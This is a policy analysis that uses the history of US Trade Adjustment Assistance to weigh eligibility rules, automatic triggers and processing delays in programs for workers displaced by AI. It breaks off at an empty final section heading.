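# Designing automatic responses to AI job losses: lessons from trade adjustment programs

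## How trade adjustment programs and automatic triggers work

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a US federal program that offers retraining, extra weeks of income and wage top-ups to workers who lose their jobs to imports or offshoring. Congress created it in 1962, and the Labor Department has certified no new groups of workers since its authority to do so lapsed in July 2022. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the program. If AI permanently eliminates large numbers of jobs, as imports did, the government will need a way to decide who gets help and when, and TAA is its longest-running attempt to do that. Senate bills from 2025 and 2026 would instead lengthen unemployment benefits automatically once the jobless rate reached a set level, without requiring anyone to establish why a particular person was out of work.

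### Displacement and ordinary unemployment

A displaced worker is someone who loses a steady job because the employer closes, shrinks or ends the work. The official count comes from a government household survey held every second January. It covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) puts the total for 2023 through 2025 at 7.4 million, of whom 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years. These categories don't show whether trade or AI caused a job loss.

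Jacob Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history of TAA for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, describes the losses that adjustment programs address as significant, concentrated and persistent. The survey shows the size of the loss fairly well. Among long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and had another by January 2026, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. The survey also gives some idea of persistence. Of all long-tenured displaced workers, 18.3 percent were still unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force, although some had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey.

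The China shock, the surge of Chinese imports after about 2000, is the clearest example of concentrated job losses. Leibenluft cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that it eliminated as many as 2 million jobs, and the losses fell hardest on particular industries and the places that depended on them. A recession spreads its layoffs more widely, and many of the jobs return. AI job losses may be less concentrated than those from trade, since AI could affect blue-collar and white-collar work across many industries at once.

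The standard American response to job loss is unemployment insurance (UI), state-run weekly payments that usually last up to 26 weeks. Claimants must have earned enough over a long enough period, generally 12 months, and must be actively looking for work, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. UI suits people who will return to a similar job within a few months much better than displaced workers who need a new occupation. Training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lasted 443 days on average in fiscal year 2021, so 26 weeks of UI would run out less than halfway through.

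### One worker's path through TAA

The median person entering TAA that year was 51 and had held the lost job for 7.2 years, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* (2022). Suppose a 51-year-old machine operator has worked for seven years at a car-parts plant. In March 2019 the company moves her production line abroad and lays off 600 people. She is covered by the rules Congress passed in 2015, which governed new petitions until the end of June 2021.

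Before a worker can apply for trade adjustment assistance, someone must file a petition on behalf of the whole group of affected workers. The petitioner can be two of the workers, their union, a company official, a state workforce official or the operator of an American Job Center, one of the local offices that deliver federal employment services. The two-page form goes to both the Labor Department and the state's governor. States file about four-fifths of petitions.

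The Labor Department then investigates why the workers lost their jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) describes the tests for eligibility. In this case, investigators must find that the firm moved production abroad and that the move "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, meaning it was an important cause but not necessarily the biggest one. A group could also qualify if competing imports rose while the firm's sales or production fell, if the firm supplied or finished goods for another firm whose workers were already certified, or if the US International Trade Commission had publicly named the firm as part of an industry injured by imports.

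If the evidence supports the petition, the department certifies that the group lost its jobs because of trade. The certification sets an "impact date", which can be up to one year before the petition, and covers everyone the plant lays off from that date until two years after certification. For example, if the impact date is March 1, 2019 and the department certifies the group on July 1, 2019, a colleague laid off in the spring of 2021 would still qualify without a new petition. If the department denies the petition, the group has 30 days to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to appeal to the Court of International Trade.

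Certification only allows the operator to apply for benefits. The state obtains a list of the workers in the group and notifies them, and she applies at her local American Job Center. To collect income support, she must have worked for the firm in at least 26 of the 52 weeks before the layoff, qualify for UI, and enroll in approved training within 26 weeks of the layoff or the certification, whichever is later. States can waive the training requirement if she is in poor health, if no suitable course exists, or if the next one has not opened yet. The state must also approve the course, and it can do so only when she has no suitable job available. A suitable job is one that requires at least equal skill and pays at least 80 percent of her old wage.

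From here she has two main options. If she trains, she draws UI first, and when that runs out the federal Trade Readjustment Allowance continues the payments at the same weekly rate. After 26 weeks of UI, she could collect 26 weeks of the basic allowance, 65 more while she stays in training, and a final 13 if she needs them to finish a degree or credential, for a total of 130 weeks. The weekly amount depends heavily on where she lives. In July 2019, the maximum UI payment for a worker without dependents was $240 in Arizona and $795 in Massachusetts.

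Her other option is to take a worse-paid job quickly and claim wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost wages. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over, and paid half the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Participants in their fifties who left the program in 2021 had earned roughly $48,400 a year before the layoff and $37,500 afterwards (the department's quarterly figures multiplied by four). With the same $10,900 drop, the operator would receive $5,450 in the first year and, because of the cap, $4,550 in the second.

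The table below lists the main benefits under the 2015 rules and the share of participants who used each one in fiscal year 2021.

| Benefit | Terms | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Case management and employment services | Skills assessment, a personal employment plan, guidance on training | 94.9% |
| Training | Course costs, with no federal limit per person; average cost $13,724 | 51.4% |
| Income support (Trade Readjustment Allowance) | Same weekly amount as UI, for up to 130 weeks including UI | 25.7% |
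| Wage insurance | Age 50 and over; half the wage gap, up to $10,000 over two years | 11.3% |
| Job search allowance | 90% of costs, up to $1,250 | 0.2% |
| Relocation allowance | 90% of moving costs, up to $1,250 | 0.3% |
| Health Coverage Tax Credit | 72.5% of qualifying insurance premiums, through the tax system | Separate program |

Two of these were rarely used. That year, 46 people nationwide received a job search allowance and 66 received a relocation allowance.

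### Six dates

Congress rewrote the program repeatedly, usually as part of a bargain over trade policy.

- 1962: the Trade Expansion Act created TAA, though officials approved no petition until 1969.
- 1974: the Trade Act loosened the eligibility test, and enrollment grew quickly.
- 1981: Congress cut the allowances and shifted the emphasis to training.
- 2002: a new Trade Act merged in a separate program for jobs lost to Mexico and Canada, and added the health tax credit.
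- 2009: the stimulus law extended TAA to service and public-sector workers and lengthened income support.
- 2022: the Labor Department's power to certify new groups lapsed.

Training became a requirement for income support in 1988. Leibenluft dates wage insurance to 2009, but the Labor Department's comparison of program versions lists an earlier form under the 2002 rules, with the same $10,000 ceiling. That form required a separate group certification and a new full-time job within 26 weeks of the layoff, and the 2009 law dropped both conditions.

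Eligibility also narrowed before the program closed. From July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022), new petitions from service workers no longer qualified, and workers whose jobs had moved abroad generally qualified only if the destination country had a free trade agreement with the United States. The operator's claim could have depended on which country her production line moved to.

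### Releasing help by rule

A trigger is a rule, written in advance, that starts or stops a policy when a published indicator crosses a threshold. Extended Benefits, a UI program dating from 1970, already uses one to add weeks of payments when a state's unemployment passes set levels. A Senate proposal summarized by Sen. Bennet's office (2025) would make that program easier to trigger. Under one condition, a state's claimants would get 13 more weeks of payments once the three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent in the state or the nation.

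Sponsors have since presented the idea as protection against AI. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced in October 2026, would allow benefits to last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Blake noted that widespread AI-driven unemployment had not yet appeared.

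Under TAA, an investigator had to establish why a particular group of workers lost their jobs before they could get benefits. A trigger only requires the government to compare a published statistic with a threshold. Once the threshold is met, everyone in the state who meets the ordinary UI conditions gets the extra weeks, whether they lost their jobs because of imports, software or a bad summer for restaurants. Nobody has to file a petition. An unsympathetic administration would also find it much harder to slow the process down, because the comparison leaves little room for discretion.

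A statewide trigger can miss a local layoff like the one at the car-parts plant. In a state with a labor force of 3 million, 600 layoffs raise the unemployment rate by 0.02 percentage points, even if none of the 600 finds work. If the rate was 4 percent beforehand, it still rounds to 4 percent, the trigger stays off, and the operator gets her usual 26 weeks of benefits. With a TAA certification, she could have received 130. In a deep recession, however, everybody in the state gets more weeks without waiting for a ruling, including displaced workers whose union or employer never filed a petition.

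The United States used both methods at once. Workers certified for TAA had to exhaust all available weeks of unemployment benefits before the trade allowance began, and weeks added in a downturn counted against the trade total. The added weeks therefore replaced part of the support that TAA would otherwise have paid and did not raise the 130-week maximum.

A trigger can also be a single event instead of a statistic. Dunn, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, suggests that states could automatically enroll workers in TAA-style benefits when they receive a WARN notice, the 60-day warning that larger employers must give under federal law before mass layoffs and plant closings. This would remove the investigation and still direct help to the workers at a particular plant, but it would leave out those whose employers are too small to have to give notice.

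"Automatic" can mean several things, but none of them removes individual decisions entirely. A UI claimant still has to apply, show enough past earnings and keep looking for work. Leibenluft distinguishes between whether TAA reached the workers it was meant for and whether it helped those it did reach. Case-by-case rulings mostly affect the first, since a group could miss out because nobody filed, the causal test was too narrow, or the answer came late. They have much less to do with whether a training course led to a better job, or whether Congress renewed the program. Anyone designing a response to AI job losses therefore has to separate the TAA failures that came from ruling on layoffs one group at a time from those that would persist under automatic rules.

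## Deciding who qualifies: workers hit by AI or all displaced workers

An automatic trigger can determine when extra help starts, but the program still needs a rule for who may claim it. There are four main options. Under a proof-of-cause rule, a worker qualifies once officials establish that AI caused the layoff, as TAA required for imports. An occupation list covers anyone who loses a job in a listed occupation. A regional rule covers people living in an area that has lost many jobs. A universal rule covers every displaced worker, whatever the cause of the layoff.

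Three invented cases make the rules easier to compare. A bank hands most of its customer calls to a voice assistant, sends the rest to a contractor overseas, and lays off a 44-year-old call-center agent. An accounting graduate applies to firms that used to hire twenty trainees a year and now hire five. A woman has worked for two years in a cafe that depends on lunch customers from an insurance office. The insurer automates its claims work and closes the office, and the cafe shuts two months later.

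### What proof of cause did to TAA

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987) shows that eligibility depended heavily on the wording of the causal test and on who applied it. The 1962 law required that imports be rising "in major part" because of tariff cuts the United States had granted in trade agreements, and that those imports be a major cause of the job losses. In the first six-plus years, the Tariff Commission, which then judged applications, approved none of the 26 filed. Leibenluft blames language that Congress had tightened during negotiations, the commission's even stricter reading of it, and apparent neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses. The first approvals came in November 1969, after the commission reinterpreted the same law.

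Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974. Workers no longer had to connect the imports to a tariff cut, and imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The Labor Department took over deciding claims and certified more than 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, half of them in 1980, when car workers applied in unprecedented numbers. The approval rate was about 65 percent in the late 1970s and 81 percent in 1980. It fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, which Leibenluft attributes to a stricter approach under the Reagan administration. Applications then dropped sharply, and one expert suspected that many workers thought the program no longer existed.

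Proving that imports had hurt a plant also didn't show that its workers had lost their jobs for good. Surveys cited in the history chapter of *Trade Adjustment Assistance* found that two-thirds of workers who drew the trade allowance in the late 1970s eventually went back to their old employers, so most recipients weren't displaced even though their claims were sound.

By the 2000s, the department's investigators routinely surveyed the firm and its customers and checked industry data to see whether anyone had switched to foreign suppliers. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that they certified 66 percent of the 7,100 petitions they investigated in fiscal years 2004 to 2006. Many of the denials had nothing to do with the cause of the layoffs. Of the 800 petitions the department denied in 2006, 44 percent failed because the workers did not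 produce an "article", as the law then covered only people who made goods. Service workers became eligible in 2009.

Investigators made mistakes as well, and some were consistently more lenient than others. Petitioners appealed 16 percent of the roughly 2,600 initial denials from those three years, and about a third of the appeals succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong. An earlier GAO audit, *Dislocated Workers* (1992), concluded that weak investigations and limited state help for petitioners could lead to wrong decisions and to some workers never filing petitions.

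### Why AI is harder to prove than imports

Imports leave evidence outside the firm. Customs data record them, and a customer can confirm that it now buys its brake parts from Mexico. AI leaves much less evidence, partly because it usually takes over only some of the tasks in a job.

Suppose an insurer employs 300 claims handlers. New software lets each of them process 8 percent more claims, and in the same year the number of claims falls by 10 percent. The insurer now needs 250 handlers and lays off 50. If the software is counted first, it accounts for about 22 of the 50 lost jobs. If the fall in claims is counted first, the software accounts for 20. Either way, the software is an important cause but not the largest. Under TAA's later wording, all 50 workers could qualify, while under a "major part" test probably none would. No investigation could identify which 20 or 22 people lost their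 jobs to software, because both causes affected the whole department at once.

The insurer could also reach 250 without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies unfilled as people retire or leave for other jobs. There would then be no layoff to investigate. An economist might estimate from hiring data how many jobs were lost this way, but that wouldn't identify the applicants who would have got them.

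Employers know more than anyone else about why they cut jobs, but they give different reasons in different settings. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, an outplacement firm that counts announced job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. New York's official layoff notices contain no cuts attributed to AI.

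### What employers have told governments so far

In March 2025 the New York Department of Labor added a checkbox to the form that employers file before a mass layoff. The employer must indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts and, if so, name the technology. By February 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI. In December 2026 Giella still found no New York notice that cited AI.

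The National Law Review offers two explanations: either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or employers aren't reporting it. The national figures make the second more likely. If just one in twenty of those companies had cut jobs partly because of AI, about eight should have ticked the box. The two sources measure different things, though. New York's rules, as Dunn describes them, apply to employers with at least 50 workers and to layoffs that hit a third of the workforce or 250 people at one site, so many smaller cuts fall outside them. Companies may also exaggerate the role of AI in public, since automation sounds better to investors than weak sales. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames unclear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

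Whatever the explanation, a benefit that depended on this checkbox would have paid nobody in New York.

Other states are trying similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed SB 951 on September 30, and from July 2027 employers there must disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state will publish a quarterly summary. The law does not change the existing penalties or the 60-day notice period, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by the employment law firm Littler. New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign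 it in August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

The main federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. Each quarter, covered companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because AI replaced or automated their work, and how many they had hired because of AI, according to the Workplace Privacy Report (2025), a law firm's blog. Reports would be due within 30 days of the end of the quarter. The Labor Department would consult the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission on the rules, taking account of company size, revenue and industry. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also counts workers whom a company is retraining for a reason "substantially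 due to artificial intelligence", and requires an industry code with every report.

"Substantially due to" is another causal test, which employers would apply. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, including this one, and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. Imperfect reports could still be useful as statistics, because they would show whether the problem is growing if the undercount stayed roughly constant. They would be much less useful for deciding individual claims, because a worker could lose the benefit through an employer's omission.

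Warner and Senator Ted Budd have also proposed the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), which would let AI providers and their business customers volunteer aggregate data on the tasks people use AI for, such as coding, translation or research. The data could help officials decide which occupations to put on a list, without anyone having to explain the cause of a layoff.

### Lists and regions

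In 2019 The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, proposed extending TAA to automation. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, and a group or an individual would submit information about the particular job loss. Leibenluft suggests a simpler form, presumptive eligibility, which treats a worker as qualified on basic evidence, such as a job in a high-risk occupation.

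The foundation's own data show how hard it would be to draw up the list. It took the 5 percent of occupations that had fared worst between 2013–15 and 2016–18 and matched them with McKinsey Global Institute scores for the share of each job that existing technology could automate. The scores were somewhat informative, since 44 percent of these occupations scored 70 percent or higher, compared with about a quarter of all occupations. But a government list with a 70 percent cutoff would have included file clerks, bank tellers and data entry keyers and left out executive secretaries, who lost 240,000 jobs, more than any other group. It would also have left out retail salespeople, telemarketers and computer programmers. The occupations above the cutoff account for only about 30 percent of the jobs lost in the foundation's table. Automation didn't cause all of these losses, so this is a rough measure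 of the error, but the gap is large. A list based on what AI could do in 2024 would probably have become outdated just as quickly.

GAO found a similar problem in 2007, when Congress was considering certifying whole industries for TAA. Under one plan, the department would investigate an industry once it had certified three petitions from it within 180 days. From 2003 to 2005, 222 industries would have met that condition, and GAO had complete data for 69 of them. If meeting the condition were enough to certify an industry, the number of eligible workers in those 69 industries could more than double. If an industry also had to show, for example, that imports had taken a growing share of its market for three years, the number would rise by less than 10 percent. Eligibility would depend on the criteria for listing an industry instead of a decision about each layoff. This would still be better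 for workers, who could look up whether they qualify on the day they are laid off, but every industry and union would have a reason to lobby over the criteria.

A regional rule would decide eligibility by area rather than occupation, as Extended Benefits already does for whole states. Using smaller areas would target help more closely, but it is unclear whether AI job losses will cluster as factory closures did. Leibenluft notes that AI use varies widely across the country, and that this pattern may not match where jobs disappear. The trade programs offer little experience of regional aid. A federal program offered loans and grants in counties that had lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement, but it took more than three years to start paying out and was allocated less than $45 million in total.

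### How the three cases come out

| | Proof that AI caused the loss | Occupation list | Affected region | All displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center agent | Only if the bank or an investigator confirms it | Yes, if call-center work is listed | Only if local losses are large | Yes |
| Graduate | No, there was no layoff | No, there is no previous occupation | Possibly, if the rule doesn't require a lost job | No |
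| Cafe worker | Very unlikely | Probably not | Yes, if the area is small enough | Yes, unless the rule requires long service |

Call-center agents are the workers most people have in mind when they talk about AI job losses, but a program that requires proof of cause could still exclude them. If a bank moved some of its calls abroad and automated the rest, the move could have qualified a laid-off agent for TAA under the 2015 rules, but the software could not. An investigator would have had to establish how much each contributed to the layoff. A list of eligible occupations would settle the agent's claim immediately. It would also cover an agent whose employer had lost a contract, but that seems a small drawback if it avoids the investigation.

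TAA had rules for people who, like the cafe worker, lost their jobs indirectly. In 2007 a supplier's workers could qualify if it sold at least 20 percent of its output to a firm with certified layoffs, or if losing that firm's business had contributed importantly to their own layoffs. The insurance office probably bought far more than 20 percent of the cafe's lunches, but the rule covered only suppliers of component parts, so the cafe worker would not have qualified. An occupation list could include her even though no machine took her job, because McKinsey rated food preparation as 91 percent automatable.

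The graduate is the hardest case because all three rules that start from a lost job exclude her, including the universal one, and she lacks the year or so of earnings that UI generally requires. Leibenluft defends the distinction between losing something and never having had it, arguing that adjustment programs respond to the particular harm of loss and that other policies exist for people who never got the chance. That is a reasonable way to define a program, but if AI mainly reduces hiring, that definition will leave out many of the people AI affects. Help for the graduate would have to be open to any jobseeker. Training is the obvious candidate, since it doesn't require a previous wage.

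### The case for naming the cause

President Kennedy originally justified TAA as an obligation, saying that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact" when the government had chosen to lower tariffs for the national good. This argument is weaker for AI because private companies mostly decide whether to adopt it, although governments that promote the technology share some responsibility. There is also evidence that job losses from trade hurt people and places more than other job losses did because they were so concentrated, but losses from AI may be more spread out.

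The political argument has more evidence behind it. Leibenluft summarizes three studies.

- Yotam Margalit used TAA applications to measure trade-related job losses before the 2004 presidential election. Voters punished the incumbent party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs, and the effect was larger where more workers had applied for help and been refused. Margalit ruled out the possibility that officials had simply denied more claims in Democratic-leaning counties.
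- Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, with 25 years of data, found that counties with more successful TAA petitions produced fewer requests for tariff protection. Rejected petitions had no such effect.
- Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher approval rates gave Donald Trump a lower share of the vote in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election. The effect was statistically significant but modest.

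These studies suggest that help can reduce the backlash against whatever caused the losses, which would matter to a government that wants to keep AI development politically acceptable. But they compare places where TAA applications were approved with places where they were denied. None compares a program that names the cause with one that gives the same help to everybody, so they can't show that help reduces backlash only if workers are told it is for trade losses. Margalit's result even counts against a narrow program, because denials were associated with more anger, and requiring proof of what caused a job loss leads to many denials.

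The unions' reaction was also less encouraging than the county results. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, supported TAA as indispensable in 1962 but was calling it "burial insurance" by 1973. James Dorn argued in *Trade Adjustment Assistance: A Case of Government Failure* that the program failed to win over organized labor between 1962 and 1981, as unions kept lobbying for protection. Very few workers had received anything by 1973, so Meany may have been objecting more to the broken promise than to the idea, but Dorn's criticism also covers the later years, when the program was generous.

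### The case for covering everyone

In 1973 President Nixon proposed shrinking TAA and eventually phasing it out in exchange for more generous unemployment benefits for all workers, but Congress expanded TAA the following year. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment raised the objection to a separate program by asking whether a worker who loses a long-held job to imports needs more help than a neighbor who loses one to automation. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022) made a similar comparison between a clothing factory worker and a waitress. An AI program would reverse TAA's bias by favoring workers who lose jobs to AI over those who lose them to imports, and it could be less fair than TAA because the workers it favors may be well-paid professionals.

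Leibenluft gives this as one reason for making most AI adjustment help universal, with extra support for workers who face unusual barriers. He also argues that TAA's designers put too much effort into keeping out ineligible workers. A worker included by mistake has still lost a job and benefits from the help, while one excluded by mistake may get only ordinary UI. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* applies the point to OpenAI's proposal for temporary safety nets in cases of "industry-specific displacement", which the think tank compares to TAA's restrictive eligibility rules. Searchlight wants Congress to expand the existing unemployment and re-employment programs for all workers.

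The strongest reason for caution about covering all displaced workers is that universal programs have tended to be less generous. From 1982 a federal program under the Job Training Partnership Act was open to every displaced worker. Its training lasted nine weeks on average, and income support nearly always stopped after the usual 26 weeks of UI, whereas TAA could support people in training for up to 78 weeks. In 1987 the Reagan administration proposed replacing both programs with a single one that would have had about twice their combined funding but dropped some of TAA's benefits. Congress could extend TAA's terms to all displaced workers, but it has never done so.

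Covering all displaced workers would cost much more than TAA, though not an enormous amount by federal standards. The Progressive Policy Institute divided TAA's 2021 budget of $633.6 million by the 107,000 workers covered that year and estimated that helping a million displaced workers would cost about $6 billion a year. That is probably low for two reasons. The 107,000 includes workers covered by a certified petition who never enrolled, so the cost per actual user would be higher. There are also more than a million displaced workers a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics count works out at about 2.5 million, and covering all of them at the same cost per head would take nearly $15 billion a year.

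A universal rule therefore still needs a definition of displacement, and writing one would reopen the argument about who deserves help. The definition has to separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals for misconduct, and permanent losses from the temporary ones that absorbed so much of TAA's money in the 1970s. Congress might also require a minimum length of service. Limiting the program to people who had held their jobs for at least three years would reduce the number who qualify to about 1.1 million a year and the cost to roughly $6.5 billion, but it would also exclude the cafe worker.

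## Shortening the wait between layoff and help

Covering every displaced worker would spare the government from working out why each job disappeared, which took up much of the wait under TAA. Workers sometimes also waited because nobody had filed a petition yet or because the employer was slow to send the state a list of names.

Most people received UI while they waited, so the delay rarely left them with no income. The bigger problem was that they couldn't plan. If the machine operator gets a job offer in week ten at two-thirds of her old wage, she can't sensibly accept or refuse it until she knows whether anyone will pay for a course. Each week of waiting also uses up one of her 26 weeks of UI.

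### One closure, day by day

GAO's 2004 audit, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, follows one layoff through the system. The petition was filed on December 18, 2002, more than three months before the company closed on March 31, 2003. The Labor Department certified the workers on July 18 and told the state on July 24. The state received a complete list of names from the company on August 21.

By then the workers had been unemployed for 143 days. To keep the extra income support, they had to enroll in training or get a waiver by September 13, about three weeks later. The law allowed 40 days for the ruling, but it took 212, so the workers did not get help on time even though the petition was filed well before the closure.

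Other groups filed much later. Because a certification reached back up to a year, workers could go many months without filing and still be eligible. The department's processing times start when a petition arrives, so they leave out this part of the wait. Stettner (2021), a fellow at The Century Foundation, pointed out in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Improving Trade Adjustment Assistance to Respond to the Pandemic Economy and Beyond*, that the petition may come only after the plant has closed.

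### From petition to ruling

The 1974 law gave the department 60 days to rule on a petition, and that limit was still in force when GAO reviewed the program in 1992. The separate program for jobs lost to Canada or Mexico had a 40-day limit, with ten days for the state's preliminary ruling and 30 for the department's final one. When Congress merged the two programs in 2002, it applied the 40-day limit to every petition filed on or after November 4 of that year.

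| Period | Petition to ruling | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2002 | 107 days (average) | 60 days |
| Fiscal year 2003, after the change | 38 days (average) | 40 days |
| Fiscal years 2004–06 | 32 days (average) | 40 days |
| Quarter after the 2009 law took effect | 153 days (average) | 40 days |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 50 days (median) | 40 days |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 83 days (median) | 40 days |

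The department decided petitions faster after 2003 because of better management as well as the new law. It gave its staff a timeline for each step of an investigation and hired more contractors as investigators. The share of petitions decided within 40 days rose from 17 percent in fiscal year 2002 to 62 percent after the change, and GAO put it at 77 percent for 2004 to 2006.

It did not last. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2021 Annual Report* (2022) gives median times above 40 days for each of five years, so the department missed its deadline on more than half of its petitions every year. The averages were probably higher still, since a median isn't affected by how slow the slowest cases are.

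In fiscal year 2021, groups of workers waited a median of 153 days to be denied and 71 days to be certified. Denials probably took longer because an investigator can certify a group as soon as it passes one of the tests, but has to rule out all of them before denying it.

### When petitions surged

The 2009 law took effect in May, during a deep recession. The department received more than three times as many petitions that quarter as in the one before. GAO's 2012 audit, also titled *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, attributes the increase partly to the recession and partly to the law's wider eligibility rules. The department also let petitioners withdraw and refile their petitions under the more generous rules, and an official estimated that about 500 did so.

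Each petition also became harder to decide. The department could now certify a group under 17 categories, up from 7. Some investigations depended on information from foreign companies, which had no legal duty to reply. The law provided no money to implement the changes, so the department paid for about 30 new staff out of its general management budget. Most arrived in July, and a new investigator needs about six months of training. The office didn't reach full capacity until January 2010, eight months after the law took effect. Many of the temporary staff left when they found permanent jobs.

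Average processing time reached 153 days, or 22 weeks. A worker whose group filed on the day of the layoff would have used up most of her 26 weeks of regular UI before the ruling arrived. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Update* (2015), from the worker advocacy group NELP, also shows the average rising, from 37 days in 2008 to more than 100. GAO also found that staff had recorded the wrong grounds for some certifications, but it didn't examine whether the rulings were wrong. Processing times had fallen substantially by the end of fiscal year 2010, but so had the number of new petitions.

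Long delays also occurred without a surge in petitions. In fiscal year 2021 the department received only 731 petitions, the fewest in five years, yet the median wait rose to 83 days. Businesses that had closed during the pandemic were slow to supply data. States had also moved TAA staff to handle the flood of UI claims, which reduced the outreach that led to petitions.

The same thing could happen with AI. A program that investigates layoffs needs the most investigators when layoffs peak, and training them takes half a year.

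### From ruling to first service

After certifying a group, the department waited several days before telling the state, so that the relevant members of Congress would hear first. The state then had to get the workers' names from an employer that might have shut down or be unwilling to cooperate. In GAO's example, these two steps took 34 days.

Delays in notifying workers mattered more after 2002, when Congress set a deadline for workers. To keep their extended income support, they had to be in training or have a waiver within 16 weeks of the layoff or eight weeks of the certification, whichever was later. The eight weeks ran from the date of certification, even if the worker heard about it later. In GAO's survey, 21 states said the Labor Department's delay in notifying them at least occasionally caused workers to miss the deadline, and 27 said the same about employers' delays in providing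 lists of laid-off workers.

Forty-one of the 50 states said the deadline got workers into training sooner. But 36 said that workers at least occasionally missed it and lost the extra income support. In one North Carolina layoff of 120 people, 20 didn't come to the job center until it was too late. Most states also reported that some workers might be choosing unsuitable courses because staff had less time to assess them. During a large layoff in rural Maine, local staff couldn't assess everybody in time, so they issued mass waivers to protect people's benefits.

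If the department missed its deadline, the petition stayed in the queue, but a worker who missed hers lost up to a year and a half of income support. Congress relaxed the workers' deadline to 26 weeks in 2009, and officials in all six states that GAO interviewed welcomed the change.

Some of the wait comes from course schedules rather than paperwork, and an automatic trigger can't change when a community college's term begins. In fiscal year 2021, states issued 1,185 waivers to people whose approved course had not started yet.

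### The petitions left behind in 2022

The U.S. Department of Labor stopped work on every open investigation when its authority to certify petitions lapsed on July 1, 2022. Its *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) lists 28 petitions that were pending that day and still pending on December 9, 2024, including one for 500 workers at Boston Scientific in California and another for 460 at Vestas Towers in Colorado.

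People kept filing anyway. By December 2024 the total had reached 995 petitions covering about 150,000 workers. The worker count is rough because it relies on the petitioners' own estimates and the list appears to count some layoffs twice. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report*, the department was archiving the new petitions in case Congress revived the program. It shut down the online filing system in May 2025. In a notice, the department now tells petitioners to use fax or email, but also says it may not accept new petitions.

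Even workers whose group had been certified lost their eligibility if they still had their jobs on July 1, 2022. This affected about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois.

### Europe's numerical test

The European Union mostly counts job losses instead of investigating them. Its European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, set up in 2006, helps member states pay for training and job-search support after large layoffs. At first the fund required 1,000 layoffs and a link to globalization. Since 2021, a government can generally apply once 200 people have lost their jobs, whatever caused the restructuring.

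That settles the cause quickly, but approving the money takes longer. The government has 12 weeks to apply. The European Commission then has 50 working days to assess a complete application, after which the European Parliament and the Council of member states must approve the spending, which they aim to do within six weeks. Together these steps can take about 28 weeks, longer than UI usually lasts. The delay does less harm than it would in TAA because the fund can reimburse services that a national employment office has already started, so workers don't have to wait if their government is willing to pay first.

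In 2013, the European Court of Auditors criticized the slow approval process and found that about a third of the money had gone to income support that member states would have paid anyway. Reimbursing governments makes this more likely, since the fund can't easily tell which support is additional.

In April 2025 the Commission proposed opening the fund to workers who still have their jobs but face imminent job loss in a restructuring. TAA already allowed training before a layoff, but only 76 of its 21,286 participants used it in fiscal year 2021. Allowing early training may therefore not be enough to get workers to start, as few people want to train for a new occupation while working full time in the old one.

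### Money that states could not pay out

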